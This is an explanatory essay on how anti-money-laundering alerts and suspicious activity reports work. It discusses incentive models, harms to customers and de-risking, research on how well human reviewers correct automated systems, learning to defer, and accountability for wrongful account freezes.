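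*A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (Takáts 2006) models how such incentives affect the information in reports. In the model, a bank handles a transfer that may be laundering. It can pay to check the transfer, which gives a signal that is usually right. The bank then decides whether to report. The government sees only whether there is a report, and uses that to decide how hard to investigate. It fines the bank if it uncovers laundering that the bank did not report, but never for reporting a lawful transfer.

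Let β be the chance that a transfer is laundering even though the bank's check found nothing wrong. Let I be the chance that the government uncovers laundering nobody reported, F the fine, and c the cost of a report. The bank reports a transfer that looks normal if the fine it can expect for silence is larger than the cost of reporting:

β × I × F > c

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 transfers are laundering and that the bank's check is right 90% of the time. Then 180 transfers look suspicious, and half of them are laundering. Of the 820 that look normal, 10 are laundering, so β is 10/820, or about 1.2%. Suppose also that I is 5%, a check costs $20 and a report costs $200.

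With a fine of $100,000, the bank can expect to lose about $61 by not reporting a normal-looking transfer. A report costs more than that, so the bank reports only the 180 suspicious transfers. If the fine rises to $1 million, the expected loss rises to about $610, which is more than a report costs, so the bank reports every transfer.

| Fine | What the bank does | Reports | Share that are right |
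|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | Checks nothing, since paying fines is cheaper | 0 | – |
| $100,000 | Reports transfers that look suspicious | 180 | 50% |
| $1 million | Reports every transfer | 1,000 | 10% |

At the highest fine, the government receives 1,000 reports but learns nothing from them, because it already knew that 10% of transfers were laundering. Takáts shows that this is worse than having no checks at all. The government catches the same number of launderers either way, but with checks, somebody has to pay for them and for the reports.

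The obvious remedy is a lower fine that is still high enough to make the bank check its customers. Takáts also suggests charging banks a fee for each report to discourage needless ones. The government could return the money to the industry as a whole, so banks would be no poorer on average. Surprisingly, Takáts finds that fines should fall as laundering becomes more harmful, because the government will then investigate harder anyway and the old fine would lead the bank to report everything.

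Cheaper reporting has the same effect as a higher fine, and Takáts warned that new technology could cause it. If a language model that drafts reports cut the cost of each one from $200 to $20, a bank facing the $100,000 fine would report all 1,000 transfers instead of 180, which would make the reports as a whole worthless.

### Whether banks really cry wolf

Takáts pointed to American data. Fines rose about sixfold between 1996 and 2001, and banks filed more and more reports, but money-laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. The pattern fits the model, but the data are only a few years of national totals, and American investigators had other priorities after the attacks of September 2001.

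Two studies from Italy reach different conclusions. One of them, *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019), compared banks that supervisors inspected in 2012 and 2013 with banks they did not inspect. The inspected banks later filed more reports, mainly where the supervisor then took action, from a letter of reprimand to a fine. High-quality reports increased as well as low-quality ones, which suggests that the banks were not just filing needless reports.

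Dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues (2022), in *Are Bankers “Crying Wolf”?*, studied reports of suspicious transactions in Italy from 2009 to 2012, after new rules had asked banks to rely more on their own judgement of risk. They concluded that bankers were probably crying wolf by filing more needless reports. Nobody can count the launderers that banks miss, so they used a theoretical model to infer that banks were missing fewer of them.

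The inspection study is the better test of how pressure affects a bank because it has a comparison group. It doesn't contradict Takáts's model, in which fines improve reporting up to a point, because Italian banks may not have reached that point.

Some banks report too little. Gao, Pacelli and colleagues (2024) found in *Dirty Money* that American banks under more pressure to make profits adopt laxer reporting policies, which attract criminal customers. U.S. Bank and TD Bank paid their penalties for underreporting. Since the same country can have both banks that underreport and banks that report almost anything, a single change in fines won't suit both.

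American policy has moved in the direction Takáts recommended. In April 2026, FinCEN proposed acting mainly on serious failures (Sidley, *Evolving AML/CFT Expectations and Enforcement Priorities*, 2026), an approach similar to Takáts's safe harbour for banks that report well. King & Spalding's *FinCEN Relaxes Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements Via Four New FAQs* (2025) presents the October 2025 guidance as an attempt to cut unnecessary reports, including defensive ones. Whether looser enforcement improves reports or just reduces checking depends on how high expected penalties are now, which nobody seems to have measured.

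Britain made a smaller change in 2023, when it raised the sum below which a bank can make certain suspicious payments without first asking the National Crime Agency for a defence against money laundering. The number of requests fell, with no marked effect on the value of assets denied to suspects, according to the agency's *SARs Annual Report 2024*. This is to be expected, because small payments hold little money to seize, but it does suggest that many of the earlier requests had achieved very little.

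### Alerts that no one may filter

Under a total ban on overrides, a bank would have to report everything the software flags, but only that. It would otherwise behave much like the bank with the million-dollar fine. In the example, the share of reports that are right would fall from 42% to 3.8%. A financial intelligence unit with time to investigate 1,000 randomly chosen reports would find about 419 launderers if reviewers had filtered the alerts and about 38 if they had not. The bank would report 80 more launderers, but the authorities would probably catch far fewer.

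The 19 American banks in the 2017 survey would have sent 16 million suspicious activity reports instead of 640,000. Sixteen million is more than three times the number the whole country files now.

The strongest reply is that the government could choose which reports to look at first instead of picking them at random. Takáts assumed that a report carries no detail, but a real one includes a written account of what happened, and a bank could attach the software's score to each alert. The authorities could then start with the highest scores. This would recover some of the lost information, but not what reviewers add, such as the lease for a second café, because the software never had it. Officials would have to ask the bank for it, and would end up doing the reviewers' job from outside the bank.

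Another reply to the concern about dilution is that investigators mostly use reports as a database. Authorised agencies ran more than 63.9 million searches of FinCEN's data in fiscal 2025. A detective who searches for one name isn't slowed much by a million reports on other people, so dilution matters less for searches than for finding new suspects. But a mistaken report still puts an innocent customer's finances in a police database because of a software error that someone at the bank could have corrected in a few minutes.

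### What happens to customers

Neither an alert nor a report stops a customer from using her account, so her trouble usually starts when the bank also holds a payment or closes the account.

Britain publishes figures on one kind of hold, the wait while the National Crime Agency decides on a request for a defence against money laundering. Banks and other businesses made 57,666 of these requests in 2024–25, about one for every 15 suspicious activity reports. Decisions took 2.8 days on average, according to CILEx Regulation's *UKFIU SARs Annual Report 2025* (2026), and refusals kept a record £382.6 million from suspects. A three-day wait is a nuisance for a customer with savings but can be much worse for someone whose rent is due. The average also excludes any time the bank spent deciding whether to make the request.

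Eight large banks closed more than 140,000 small-business accounts in a year, about 2.7% of the total, according to figures published in 2024 by the Treasury Committee of Britain's House of Commons. The banks had many reasons, including dormant accounts and owners who didn't answer requests for information, so the figure isn't a count of people harmed by false alerts.

False alerts are not spread evenly across customers. Suppose 50,000 of the million customers regularly send money to relatives abroad, and that they launder money no more often than anyone else. Rules about foreign transfers wrongly flag 10% of the innocent people in this group and about 1.6% of everyone else. The overall rate is still 2%, but this group, 5% of customers, receives a quarter of the false alerts.

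Review reduces the number of innocent people reported, but it does not make the reporting fairer. If reviewers clear 95% of the false alerts in both groups, people who send money abroad still make up about 250, or a quarter, of the 999 innocent people the bank reports. If foreign payments are harder to check and reviewers clear only 90% of those false alerts, that number doubles to about 500, or 40% of all the innocent people reported. These figures are invented, but a bank could calculate the real ones from its own records.

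Migrants are an obvious concern, since many of them send money home through money-transfer firms. Orrick (2026) describes a FinCEN analysis of 67,540 reports from 2023 to 2025 about suspected human smuggling. Money services businesses, the category that includes these firms, filed about 97% of the reports but accounted for only $519 million of the $4.9 billion involved. Their average report concerned about $8,000, compared with more than $2 million for a bank's. Firms would file many reports about small sums if they were flagging ordinary remittances, but also if smugglers were collecting fees from one family at a time. The analysis doesn't show how many of the reports were wrong.

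In a 2022 US poll by the Institute for Social Policy and Understanding, which studies American Muslims, 27% of Muslims said they had had problems with a bank, roughly twice the share among the general public. The poll can't establish why, because a customer whose transfer is late can't tell whether the cause was a money-laundering alert, a name resembling one on a sanctions list, or a clerk's prejudice.

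Charities that work abroad report even more trouble. The Charity & Security Network, an American association of such groups, surveyed US nonprofits for a 2017 report. Of those working abroad, about two-thirds had difficulties with banks, more than a third had faced delayed transfers, and about 6% had had an account closed. The network campaigns on the subject, and charities that had trouble with banks may have been more likely to respond. But a delayed transfer to a clinic in a war zone can do a good deal of harm.

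There is less research on the effects of AI monitoring specifically. *Smart Compliance or Silent Violation* (Makmur, 2025) examines Indonesian banks and lists the missing evidence, including how automated decisions affect the people flagged and what those people say about it. Makmur proposes that Indonesia tell people afterwards that a system flagged them and the bank reported them, unless the police can justify continued secrecy. Researchers could then ask these people how they were affected, and innocent customers would have a first chance to learn of a mistake, though for many this would come long after the delayed payment.

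### Customers whom banks avoid altogether

Some of these customers never triggered an alert. A bank can decide that money-transfer firms, or charities active in Syria, are not worth the trouble and close all their accounts at once, a practice the industry calls de-risking.

In 2013 Barclays told many money-transfer firms that it would stop serving them. One was Dahabshiil, which Somalis in Britain used to send money home. Dahabshiil won a court order that temporarily kept its account open. The next year HSBC wrote to Finsbury Park Mosque in London that serving it now fell outside the bank's "risk appetite", and closed its account. Neither bank needed to find a suspicious payment to make these decisions.

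False alerts and decisions to drop whole categories of customers need different remedies. Better software can prevent a false alert, and an independent reviewer can clear a customer who was wrongly flagged. Neither helps a customer whom the bank has dropped because of her category. For her, the useful questions are who approved the policy and whether the bank has to assess each customer individually.

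Risk categories are crude. The 19 American banks classed about 2.36 million customers as "high risk" in 2017. At the median bank, about 6% of these customers were the subject of a SAR, and law enforcement followed up on 0.3%. A bank that closed every high-risk account would mostly be closing accounts of customers it had never reported.

False alerts can lead to de-risking because reviewing them costs money. Suppose a small remittance firm earns a bank $300 a year and sets off one false alert a month. If each alert takes 20 minutes to review at $50 an hour, the reviews cost $200 a year. Banks claim that a report takes 21 hours, so filing just one would cost more than $1,000 and wipe out several years of profit. The bank may therefore close the account even if its reviewers cleared every alert.

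The US Treasury's 2023 strategy on de-risking supports this account. It found that small money-transfer firms and charities working in dangerous places were among the customers most affected, and that profitability was the main factor in banks' decisions. Compliance costs are only part of profitability, so reducing false alerts would not lead banks to take back all of these customers. A total ban on overrides would probably lead banks to drop more of them, since the bank would have to file a report for each of the remittance firm's twelve alerts a year.

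## How well human reviewers correct the machine

In the earlier example of a bank with a million customers, reviewers cleared 95% of the false alerts and kept 90% of the correct alerts. Those figures were invented, and the case for letting independent reviewers clear alerts depends on the actual rates.

Banks seldom learn which customers laundered money, so researchers have mostly studied people who check machines in other work, such as card fraud and pathology, where somebody can establish the right answer. In these experiments, people often correct the machine when they are better at the task than it is, but they tend to make its results worse when the machine is better.

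### Automation bias, algorithm aversion and alert fatigue

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as a tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and to discount information that contradicts them. According to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), this leads people either to follow wrong advice or to miss a problem because the machine did not point it out. Suppose a language model recommends dismissing the alert on Joan Pettifer's café because trade picks up in May. A reviewer who agrees without looking at the flat card takings has followed wrong advice, while one who checks only the deposits the software listed may never notice the payments to the car dealer.

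Algorithm aversion means distrusting a machine too readily, often after seeing it make a mistake. A reviewer who has seen a new model wrongly flag three dentists for buying equipment may ignore its next high score, even if the model is right more often than the reviewer.

Alert fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from handling too many alerts, most of them false. A reviewer may have already cleared forty-nine alerts that day, and the next one looks much like the others.

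Fatigue, automation bias and algorithm aversion can all lead a reviewer to clear an alert, but they would leave different traces in a bank's records. A tired reviewer would spend less time on each alert and clear more of them as the day went on, which the bank could see from timestamps. The bank needs some test cases with known answers to detect the other two. A reviewer with automation bias would accept most of the model's wrong recommendations, while one with algorithm aversion would reject many of its right ones.

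Automation bias also causes different harm as the software changes. Rule-based alerts only flag activity for a closer look, so reviewers who follow them too readily produce needless reports. If a language model recommends dismissing most alerts, the same bias leads reviewers to miss launderers.

*Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients* (Nanji et al., 2014) examined the warnings that software in American clinics showed to staff prescribing drugs. The staff overrode 53% of the warnings, and the researchers judged 53% of the overrides they sampled to be appropriate. That share was 92% for allergy warnings and 12% for warnings about kidney function. A bank's overall clearance rate could similarly combine alerts from one rule that reviewers clear correctly with alerts from another that they have stopped reading.

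There is less evidence on how to reduce alert fatigue. Computer-security teams also get large numbers of false alerts, and *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) reviews 87 studies of software meant to help them. Only nine of those studies used real alert data or a working security centre.

### Fraud analysts and a model's score

Two experiments on card fraud used a setup fairly similar to a bank's review queue. A large online retailer used a model to score each purchase for fraud. The retailer automatically approved most low-scoring purchases and rejected high-scoring ones, and professional analysts decided the cases in between. The researchers could later check the analysts' decisions because cardholders dispute fraudulent charges.

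Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, gave three fraud analysts 1,300 purchases to review in three stages. In the first stage, the analysts saw only the details of each purchase. In the second, they also saw the model's score, and in the third, an explanation listing the six facts that had most influenced the score. Half the purchases were fraudulent, so guessing would be right half the time.

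Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, repeated the experiment with the same three analysts. They used the real fraud rate of 15% and 500 purchases per condition, and let the analysts refer difficult cases to a senior colleague. The ranges in the table cover three methods of generating explanations.

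| What the analysts saw | Accuracy, 2021 | Seconds per decision, 2021 | Accuracy, 2022 | Seconds per decision, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase details | 62% | 60 | 77% | 79 |
| Details and score | 51% | 45 | 82% | 51 |
| Details, score and explanation | 57–60% | 43–50 | 81–83% | 58–67 |

In the first experiment, the score made the analysts faster, but their accuracy was no better than chance. In the second, it made them both faster and more accurate. Amarasinghe and colleagues attribute the difference to the experimental design. The analysts were used to seeing far less fraud, so a sample that was half fraudulent purchases may have misled them. The first result was also statistically weak because each of the first two stages had only 200 purchases.

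The second experiment is the better guide, but accuracy is a poor measure of how well its analysts did. Because 15% of the purchases were fraudulent, an analyst who approved every purchase would have been right 85% of the time, more often than the real analysts were under any condition. Similarly, at a bank where 95% of alerts are false, a reviewer who dismissed every alert without reading it would be 95% accurate.

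The share of fraud that the analysts caught is more informative, and it was about 49% with or without the score. The score mainly reduced wrong rejections of legitimate purchases, from 19% to 12%. Analysts with the score also referred fewer cases to a senior colleague, 2.2% instead of 5.9%. Amarasinghe and colleagues counted each referral as ten extra minutes, so the drop in referrals alone would account for about 22 of the 28 seconds saved per decision. Fewer referrals would also save time in money-laundering review, but a referral there may be how a difficult case gets proper attention.

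Explanations slowed the analysts down and did not significantly improve their decisions. Explanations made of randomly chosen facts worked about as well as real ones. Yet the analysts said they were sure of 27 to 36% of their decisions when they had a real explanation, compared with 24% when they had only the score. A bank that asked its reviewers whether explanations helped could therefore wrongly conclude that they did.

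### When people improve on the machine

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from many fields that had tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reported differences in standard deviations, where 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. On average, people with AI did 0.64 better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of people or AI did better alone.

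The average conceals a sharp split. Where people alone were better than the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46. Where the AI was better, adding people made the results worse than the AI's alone, by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with one set of experiments in which the AI was right 73% of the time on two tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
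| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

People who are good at a task also seem to know when to trust the machine. People who are bad at the task may overrule the machine when it is right and follow it when it is wrong.

Reviewers who check alerts from fixed rules are probably in the same position as the people identifying birds. The rules flag mostly innocent customers, and reviewers can see leases, invoices and company registers that the rules don't use. Reviewers have less of an advantage over a language model that has read the same file. *Can AI spot AML red flags?* (Randall, 2026) reports a test of 14 AI models on money-laundering investigations. The best model passed only 43%. That leaves plenty for people to correct, but without human investigators' results on the same cases, the test is little evidence of whether people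 or models do better.

Cetin Duransoy, who runs the American business of the fintech company Revolut, has claimed the opposite. He said that AI performs "statistically significantly better" than people at reviewing transactions, and that human reviewers now look into much more complex cases, according to American Banker's *AI beats humans at transaction monitoring, Revolut US CEO says*. An executive's remark at a conference is weak evidence, but his claim and the test results could both be true, because judging a transaction is a smaller task than completing an investigation.

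The pattern in the pooled results persists with better AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier study. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone, by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few experiments had tested the AI alone. Results varied widely between experiments, so neither average predicts what would happen at a particular bank.

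The new analysis also found better results where people and AI did different parts of a task, and where the AI explained its answers, although the earlier analysis had found no significant benefit from explanations. Research cited in *Trusting the Tool* offers a possible reason for such differences. Explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone, but can increase it otherwise. A reviewer can quickly check whether a payment cited by a language model took place, but would find it much harder to check whether an account's age should have raised its score by 12 points.

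### How often people accept wrong advice

People follow wrong AI advice less often than warnings about automation bias might suggest, but the rate depends on who they are and how the work is set up. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US Military Academy with members of the public on an identification task. When the task was easy and the AI's advice was wrong, cadets had about an 8% chance of following it, compared with 18% for the public. Cadets differ from the public in many ways, so this doesn't prove that their training caused the gap.

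*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) tested medical experts who estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with an AI's estimate. In 67 of 560 assessments, they switched to the AI's side on whether the share was above 25%. This corrected a mistake in 29 cases and replaced a right answer with a wrong one in 38, so by that measure the advice did slightly more harm than good. Under time pressure, the experts did not abandon right answers more often, but their mistakes were larger. Similarly, a reviewer who has six minutes per money-laundering alert might abandon right answers no more often than one who has twenty, but make worse mistakes.

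In *Bias in the Loop*, 2,784 people checked figures that an AI had extracted from companies' greenhouse gas emissions reports, accepting each figure or flagging it as wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that people corrected fewer errors if a correction took extra work or if they had a favourable view of AI.

In many review queues, clearing an alert is probably easier than escalating it, since clearing can take one click and escalating means writing up the case. American banks also do not have to document a decision not to file a suspicious activity report. A reviewer with no interest in the customer may therefore lean towards clearing the alert, as an account manager would want, simply to save effort. A bank could reduce the difference in effort by requiring a short written reason for either choice, though with sixty alerts a day even two sentences each would take a fair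 amount of time.

### Money-laundering staff and language models

Very little of this evidence comes from people who review money-laundering alerts. *AI for Anti-Money Laundering*, a master's dissertation (Bagashvili, 2025), comes closest to a controlled experiment. Fifty-two anti-money-laundering employees at a bank in the country of Georgia each did two tasks with a language model and two without. The four tasks were reviewing a contract in Slovak, summarising a Russian document about a company, searching for bad press about a company and checking the background of a person applying for an account.

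With the language model, a task took 13.8 minutes on average instead of 28.5, and accuracy rose from 78.3% to 83.9%. This is encouraging for background research, especially in foreign languages. But staff didn't have to decide whether to clear an alert, and the accuracy score doesn't show how often they accepted a wrong answer from the model.

Other studies rely more on the opinions of the people using the software. In *Co-Investigator AI* (2025), six investigators at a financial technology company rated suspicious activity reports drafted by an AI. They gave the drafts 70% for completeness and estimated that the tool saved 61% of their time. The Omaha bank FNBO says in Crosman's *How FNBO uses agentic AI to investigate financial crime* (2026) that AI agents halve the time needed to research alerts. Reviewers could use that time to think more about each case, or the bank could assign them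 more cases.

*Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes a system that looks for money mules and uses a language model to explain why each account is suspicious. Three full-time analysts used it for a month at a working institution. The share of alerts that proved worthwhile rose from 61% to over 89%, and the number of alerts per month rose from 211 to 302. The analysts said the explanations made the work less tiring.

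The software may have improved that much, but if the figures depend on the analysts' own verdicts, as such figures usually do, automation bias could also have raised them. An explanation of why a transaction looks suspicious could lead an analyst to uphold an alert they should have cleared. Withholding the explanation from a random half of the alerts would help separate real improvement from automation bias.

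None of these studies measured how often independent reviewers wrongly clear alerts or catch a model's wrong recommendation. *Dynamic Trust Modulation and Human Oversight in AI Driven AML Systems*, a literature review, also finds a critical gap in research on how analysts' trust and fatigue affect their decisions. Crosman (2026) reports in *Another potential AI problem* that bank leaders have begun to fear that bored staff will miss the mistakes of models that are usually right.

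### Can oversight rules rely on people?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), the policy researcher Ben Green finds that the vast majority of research suggests people cannot reliably provide the oversight legislators expect, which is to catch an algorithm's errors, correct its biases and allow for unusual cases. He argues that requiring this oversight also creates a false sense of security about using a poor algorithm and reduces the accountability of the companies that sold it and the officials who adopted it.

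Green writes about governments, but a bank could make the same mistake. Suppose a bank would normally reject a model that wrongly recommends closing one account in ten. It might accept the model because EU law requires meaningful human intervention in such decisions and an employee will approve each closure. If the employee nearly always agrees, the customers are no better protected, and the bank can blame the employee for the mistakes.

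The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, has made a similar case. EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) lists twelve mistaken assumptions:

- Two concern the technology. People assume that a system will meet only the conditions its designers planned for, and that it will hand unusual cases to a person.
- Seven concern people and machines together. People assume that automation doesn't influence human judgement, that a decision isn't automated if a person supervises it, and that the supervisor has the authority to overrule the system and the controls to do so. They also assume that people and machines work better together, that explanations improve oversight, and that oversight can make up for a system's faults.
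- Three concern the supervisors, whom people assume to know what to do, to be able to do it, and to have suitable intentions.

Several of the EDPS's examples involve workplaces that made it hard for reviewers to correct the machine. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to decide how much help unemployed people received. Advisers could officially override it, but they were overworked, and some local managers discouraged or banned overrides. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, staff were supposed to check automated debt notices to welfare recipients, but many sent them without a proper review because their targets rewarded volume.

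The EDPS also describes a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre of 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. They were no more likely to follow an AI system designed to reduce bias than one that was not, and they tended to put their employer's interests ahead of fairness. Removing reviewers' bonuses may therefore not be enough to make them independent of the bank's interests.

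Defenders of human review can reply that much of the discouraging evidence comes from non-experts who had reason to rush. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Many of the nine used online workers who knew little about the task and had a reason to finish quickly. The four studies without automation bias all tested experts on tasks from their own field, and the studies that did find it in such experts found much weaker effects. This is a fair objection to Green's more sweeping claims, but it is less reassuring about an expert reviewer who has sixty alerts a day and therefore good reason to hurry.

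The other reply is that banks can improve the conditions in which people review alerts. Drawing on work by Sterz and colleagues, the EDPS says that people overseeing a system need a way to intervene, relevant information, real authority and suitable intentions, and that organisations should also give them enough time. With more information and time, NatWest's investigators might have reported the gold dealer, but they would still have had to question the relationship manager's explanations.

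Banks can also ask reviewers to decide before they see the AI's recommendation, which reduces over-reliance, according to research that *Trusting the Tool* cites. A reviewer would examine Pettifer's payments, record a provisional view, and only then open the model's advice. This would use up much of the time the AI was supposed to save, so a bank might do it only for the harder cases.

Green's argument doesn't support letting account managers clear alerts, since they have the same human weaknesses as other reviewers plus a financial interest. It also doesn't show that nobody should clear them. Removing reviewers who miss many of a model's mistakes would help only if those reviewers also reverse enough of its correct answers to outweigh the mistakes they catch. That happened with the fake hotel reviews, but it is unlikely with a rule that flags mostly innocent people.

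### Learning to defer

If people improve some decisions and spoil others, a bank would like to know which cases to give them. In learning to defer, software is trained both to judge cases and to predict which ones a person would judge better. It decides the rest itself. Let m be the expected cost of the model's mistakes on a case, h the expected cost of a reviewer's mistakes on the same case, and r the cost of the reviewer's time. The software should send the case to the reviewer if

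h + r < m

Suppose a reviewer has time to check two of the following four alerts, and every mistake does equal harm. The percentages are invented.

| Alert | Chance that the model is wrong | Chance that the reviewer is wrong | Reduction from review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular salary payment | 1% | 1% | 0 |
| Café with tripled cash deposits | 30% | 5% | 25 points |
| Charity sending money abroad | 20% | 10% | 10 points |
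| Transfers through seven accounts | 35% | 45% | −10 points |

The reviewer should get the café and the charity. A simpler system that sent people the cases where the model was least certain would send the seven accounts and the café, and the reviewer would probably make the decision on the seven accounts worse. The online retailer used such a system when it gave its analysts the purchases with middling scores, and they missed half the fraud among them.

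*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and Jesus, 2024) extended the method to teams in which each analyst can handle only so many cases. The system accounts for missed fraud costing more than a false alarm, and it needs only one analyst's opinion on each past case. In tests on fraud detection, it reduced the cost of mistakes by 8.4% on average. The nine analysts on each team were simulated, though, so the result doesn't show how well the system would predict real analysts' mistakes.

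Alerts can also pile up while reviewers are busy. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) factors delays into the decision whether to send a case to a person. It also deals with the problem that the software learns the right answer only for cases that somebody reviews.

A more basic difficulty is that banks usually treat their reviewers' decisions as the right answers. By that standard reviewers never make mistakes, so the software would send them as many cases as they had time for. To measure reviewers' mistakes, a bank would first need independent judgements on some of the same cases, for example from senior investigators who had not seen the reviewers' conclusions.

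*Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026) examines a signal that is easier to obtain, the disagreement between a conventional model and a language-model agent that has investigated the case. A bank could send people the alerts on which the two disagree, even if it doesn't know how accurate its reviewers are. But if neither has the lease for Pettifer's second café, they may agree on the same wrong answer, and the case would never reach a person who could ask her about it.

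All of these systems depend on how many cases people can review, and the bank decides how many reviewers to hire. If an executive halves the team, the software will send reviewers half as many alerts and decide the rest itself, so staffing would limit review much as it did at U.S. Bank. The compliance officer would need the authority to refuse such a cut, or to stop the software from clearing the alerts that reviewers no longer have time for.

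## Accountability that could justify insulated detection

Suppose a bank keeps account managers away from alerts and executives away from thresholds, and the customer never learns that an alert exists. If the system is wrong about her, the people who know her best can't stop it, and she can't object because she doesn't know about it. Insulation protects detection from some bad influences, but an innocent customer also loses some of the ways she might get help. A bank that insulates detection therefore needs other ways to find and reverse mistakes, and someone who is accountable for them.

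### One frozen account

A bank can tie account restrictions to alerts, although an alert alone doesn't freeze an account. Suppose Joan Pettifer's bank restricts any business account that its model scores above 90. This time she really has opened a second café, and the lease is in the lending department's files, which the model doesn't use. Her account scores 92. A reviewer who has six minutes for the case confirms the restriction on Thursday, and on Friday Pettifer can't pay her staff.

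The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that in some cases like this nobody is responsible. On the traditional view, people are responsible for what a machine does only if they can know how it will behave and have some control over it. A machine that keeps learning while in use can behave in ways that neither its makers nor its operator could predict. Matthias thought society would have to either give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility can't close.

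The bank might retrain its model every month on reviewers' latest decisions, and in May the model might start giving high scores to cash businesses that pay their suppliers quickly. No engineer chose this change and the reviewer couldn't see it, so by Matthias's test neither is responsible for the unpaid wages. With a fixed filter, someone can be held responsible, because whoever set a $30,000 cash limit could have worked out which cafés it would flag.

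But the gap is narrower than it looks. The bank could predict that the model would pick people like Pettifer, even if nobody could predict that it would pick her. Suppose tests show that one in five accounts scoring above 90 is innocent, and 200 accounts a month score that high. An executive who has accounts frozen automatically above that score has decided, with both knowledge and control, to freeze the accounts of about 40 innocent customers a month. Even if nobody ran the tests, somebody decided to use the model without them.

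The law can also leave a customer without a remedy when no machine learning is involved. Jayesh Shah found out which officer at HSBC had held up his money but still got no compensation, because the officer's suspicion was genuine.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described a different danger, that people will blame the wrong person. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argued that in an automated system, the nearest human operator can absorb the blame, protecting the technology and the company behind it. Her examples include the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, where much of the blame fell on operators who had confusing information and limited control.

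At Pettifer's bank, the reviewer is the crumple zone. Her name is on the confirmation, but she had a score without reasons and no access to the lease. If the bank disciplines her and changes nothing else, next month's 40 innocent customers will be no better off. Insulation makes this outcome more likely, because only a few people can release an account and one of them is always available to blame. Some reviewers do deserve blame, such as one who had the lease on the screen and ignored it.

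In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), which grew out of the debate on autonomous weapons, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a test for whether people are really in control. Their tracking condition requires the system to respond to the reasons that matter in the situation, such as the lease. Their tracing condition requires that the outcome be traceable to at least one person who designed or used the system and who understands both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

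Pettifer's bank fails the tracing condition, which requires one person who understands both the model and their own responsibility for its effects. The engineer understands the model but considers frozen accounts the compliance department's business. The reviewer knows she may be blamed but doesn't know what a score of 92 means. The executive signed the policy after a ten-minute presentation and wrongly believes that 92 means a 92% chance of guilt. To meet the condition, the bank can name an officer before it connects the score to the freeze, show the officer that one in five frozen customers will be innocent, and get the officer's written agreement to answer for those freezes.

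An officer who meets the tracing condition may still be unable to help the customer. For Pettifer's staff to be paid, the officer also needs the authority to release her account that afternoon.

### What each safeguard catches

An independent compliance officer mainly protects detection from the business side of the bank. In its April proposal to rewrite the rules for American anti-money-laundering programmes, FinCEN (2026) calls the officer's "authority, independence, and access to resources" critical. Under the proposal, the officer should be able to make decisions about the programme, and someone whose other duties interfere with the role generally would not qualify. This would help against an executive who wants a report withdrawn, but less so when the compliance department is itself the problem, as it was at U.S. Bank.

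Unalterable logs make it possible to detect deleted alerts and excuses invented later. One way to build such a log is to have software calculate a short code, called a hash, from each entry and the previous entry's hash. If someone edits an old entry, its hash no longer matches, and neither do the hashes that follow. The bank can send the latest hash to its auditor every night, so that nobody can recalculate the whole chain without being detected. The log has to cover thresholds, exemptions and customer profiles as well as alerts.

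Each entry also needs a reason. At UBS, employees closed a series of alerts on the grounds that the spreadsheet had raised them "in error". A count of how often that reason appeared would have been a good clue that wires were going unmonitored, although a log can't show when a plausible reason is false.

A second reviewer can, at least sometimes, catch the first reviewer's mistakes if they haven't seen the first reviewer's conclusion. Reviewing every alert twice would roughly double the work, so a bank might keep second reviews for decisions that do immediate harm, such as freezing an account, and for alerts that a reviewer wants to clear after talking to the account manager. A second review of that kind might have exposed how little NatWest's investigators had checked about the gold dealer.

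The April 2026 guidance from the Federal Reserve and two other regulators describes model validation as checking whether the software's design makes sense, whether its results match what really happened, and whether it keeps working as conditions change. The second check is the hardest for money laundering because banks rarely learn what happened. The guidance also asks for "effective challenge", meaning criticism from people with enough expertise, independence and standing in the bank to get a model changed. The U.S. Bank employee who validated his own software had the expertise but was not independent.

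Validation should start with a simple count of transactions. If the payments system sent 10,000 wires yesterday and the monitoring system received 9,500, statistical work on the 9,500 will not reveal that 500 are missing.

An outside audit can catch the compliance department's own failures. Under FinCEN's proposal, whoever tests the programme must be independent of the rest of it, which generally rules out anyone who reports to the compliance officer. A consultant who trained the staff or helped write the controls may also have a conflict of interest. FinCEN wants auditors to use objective criteria and not substitute their own judgement for the bank's. So an auditor could easily report that a third of the sampled clearances had no recorded reason, but might hesitate to say that a threshold with a well-written justification is too high.

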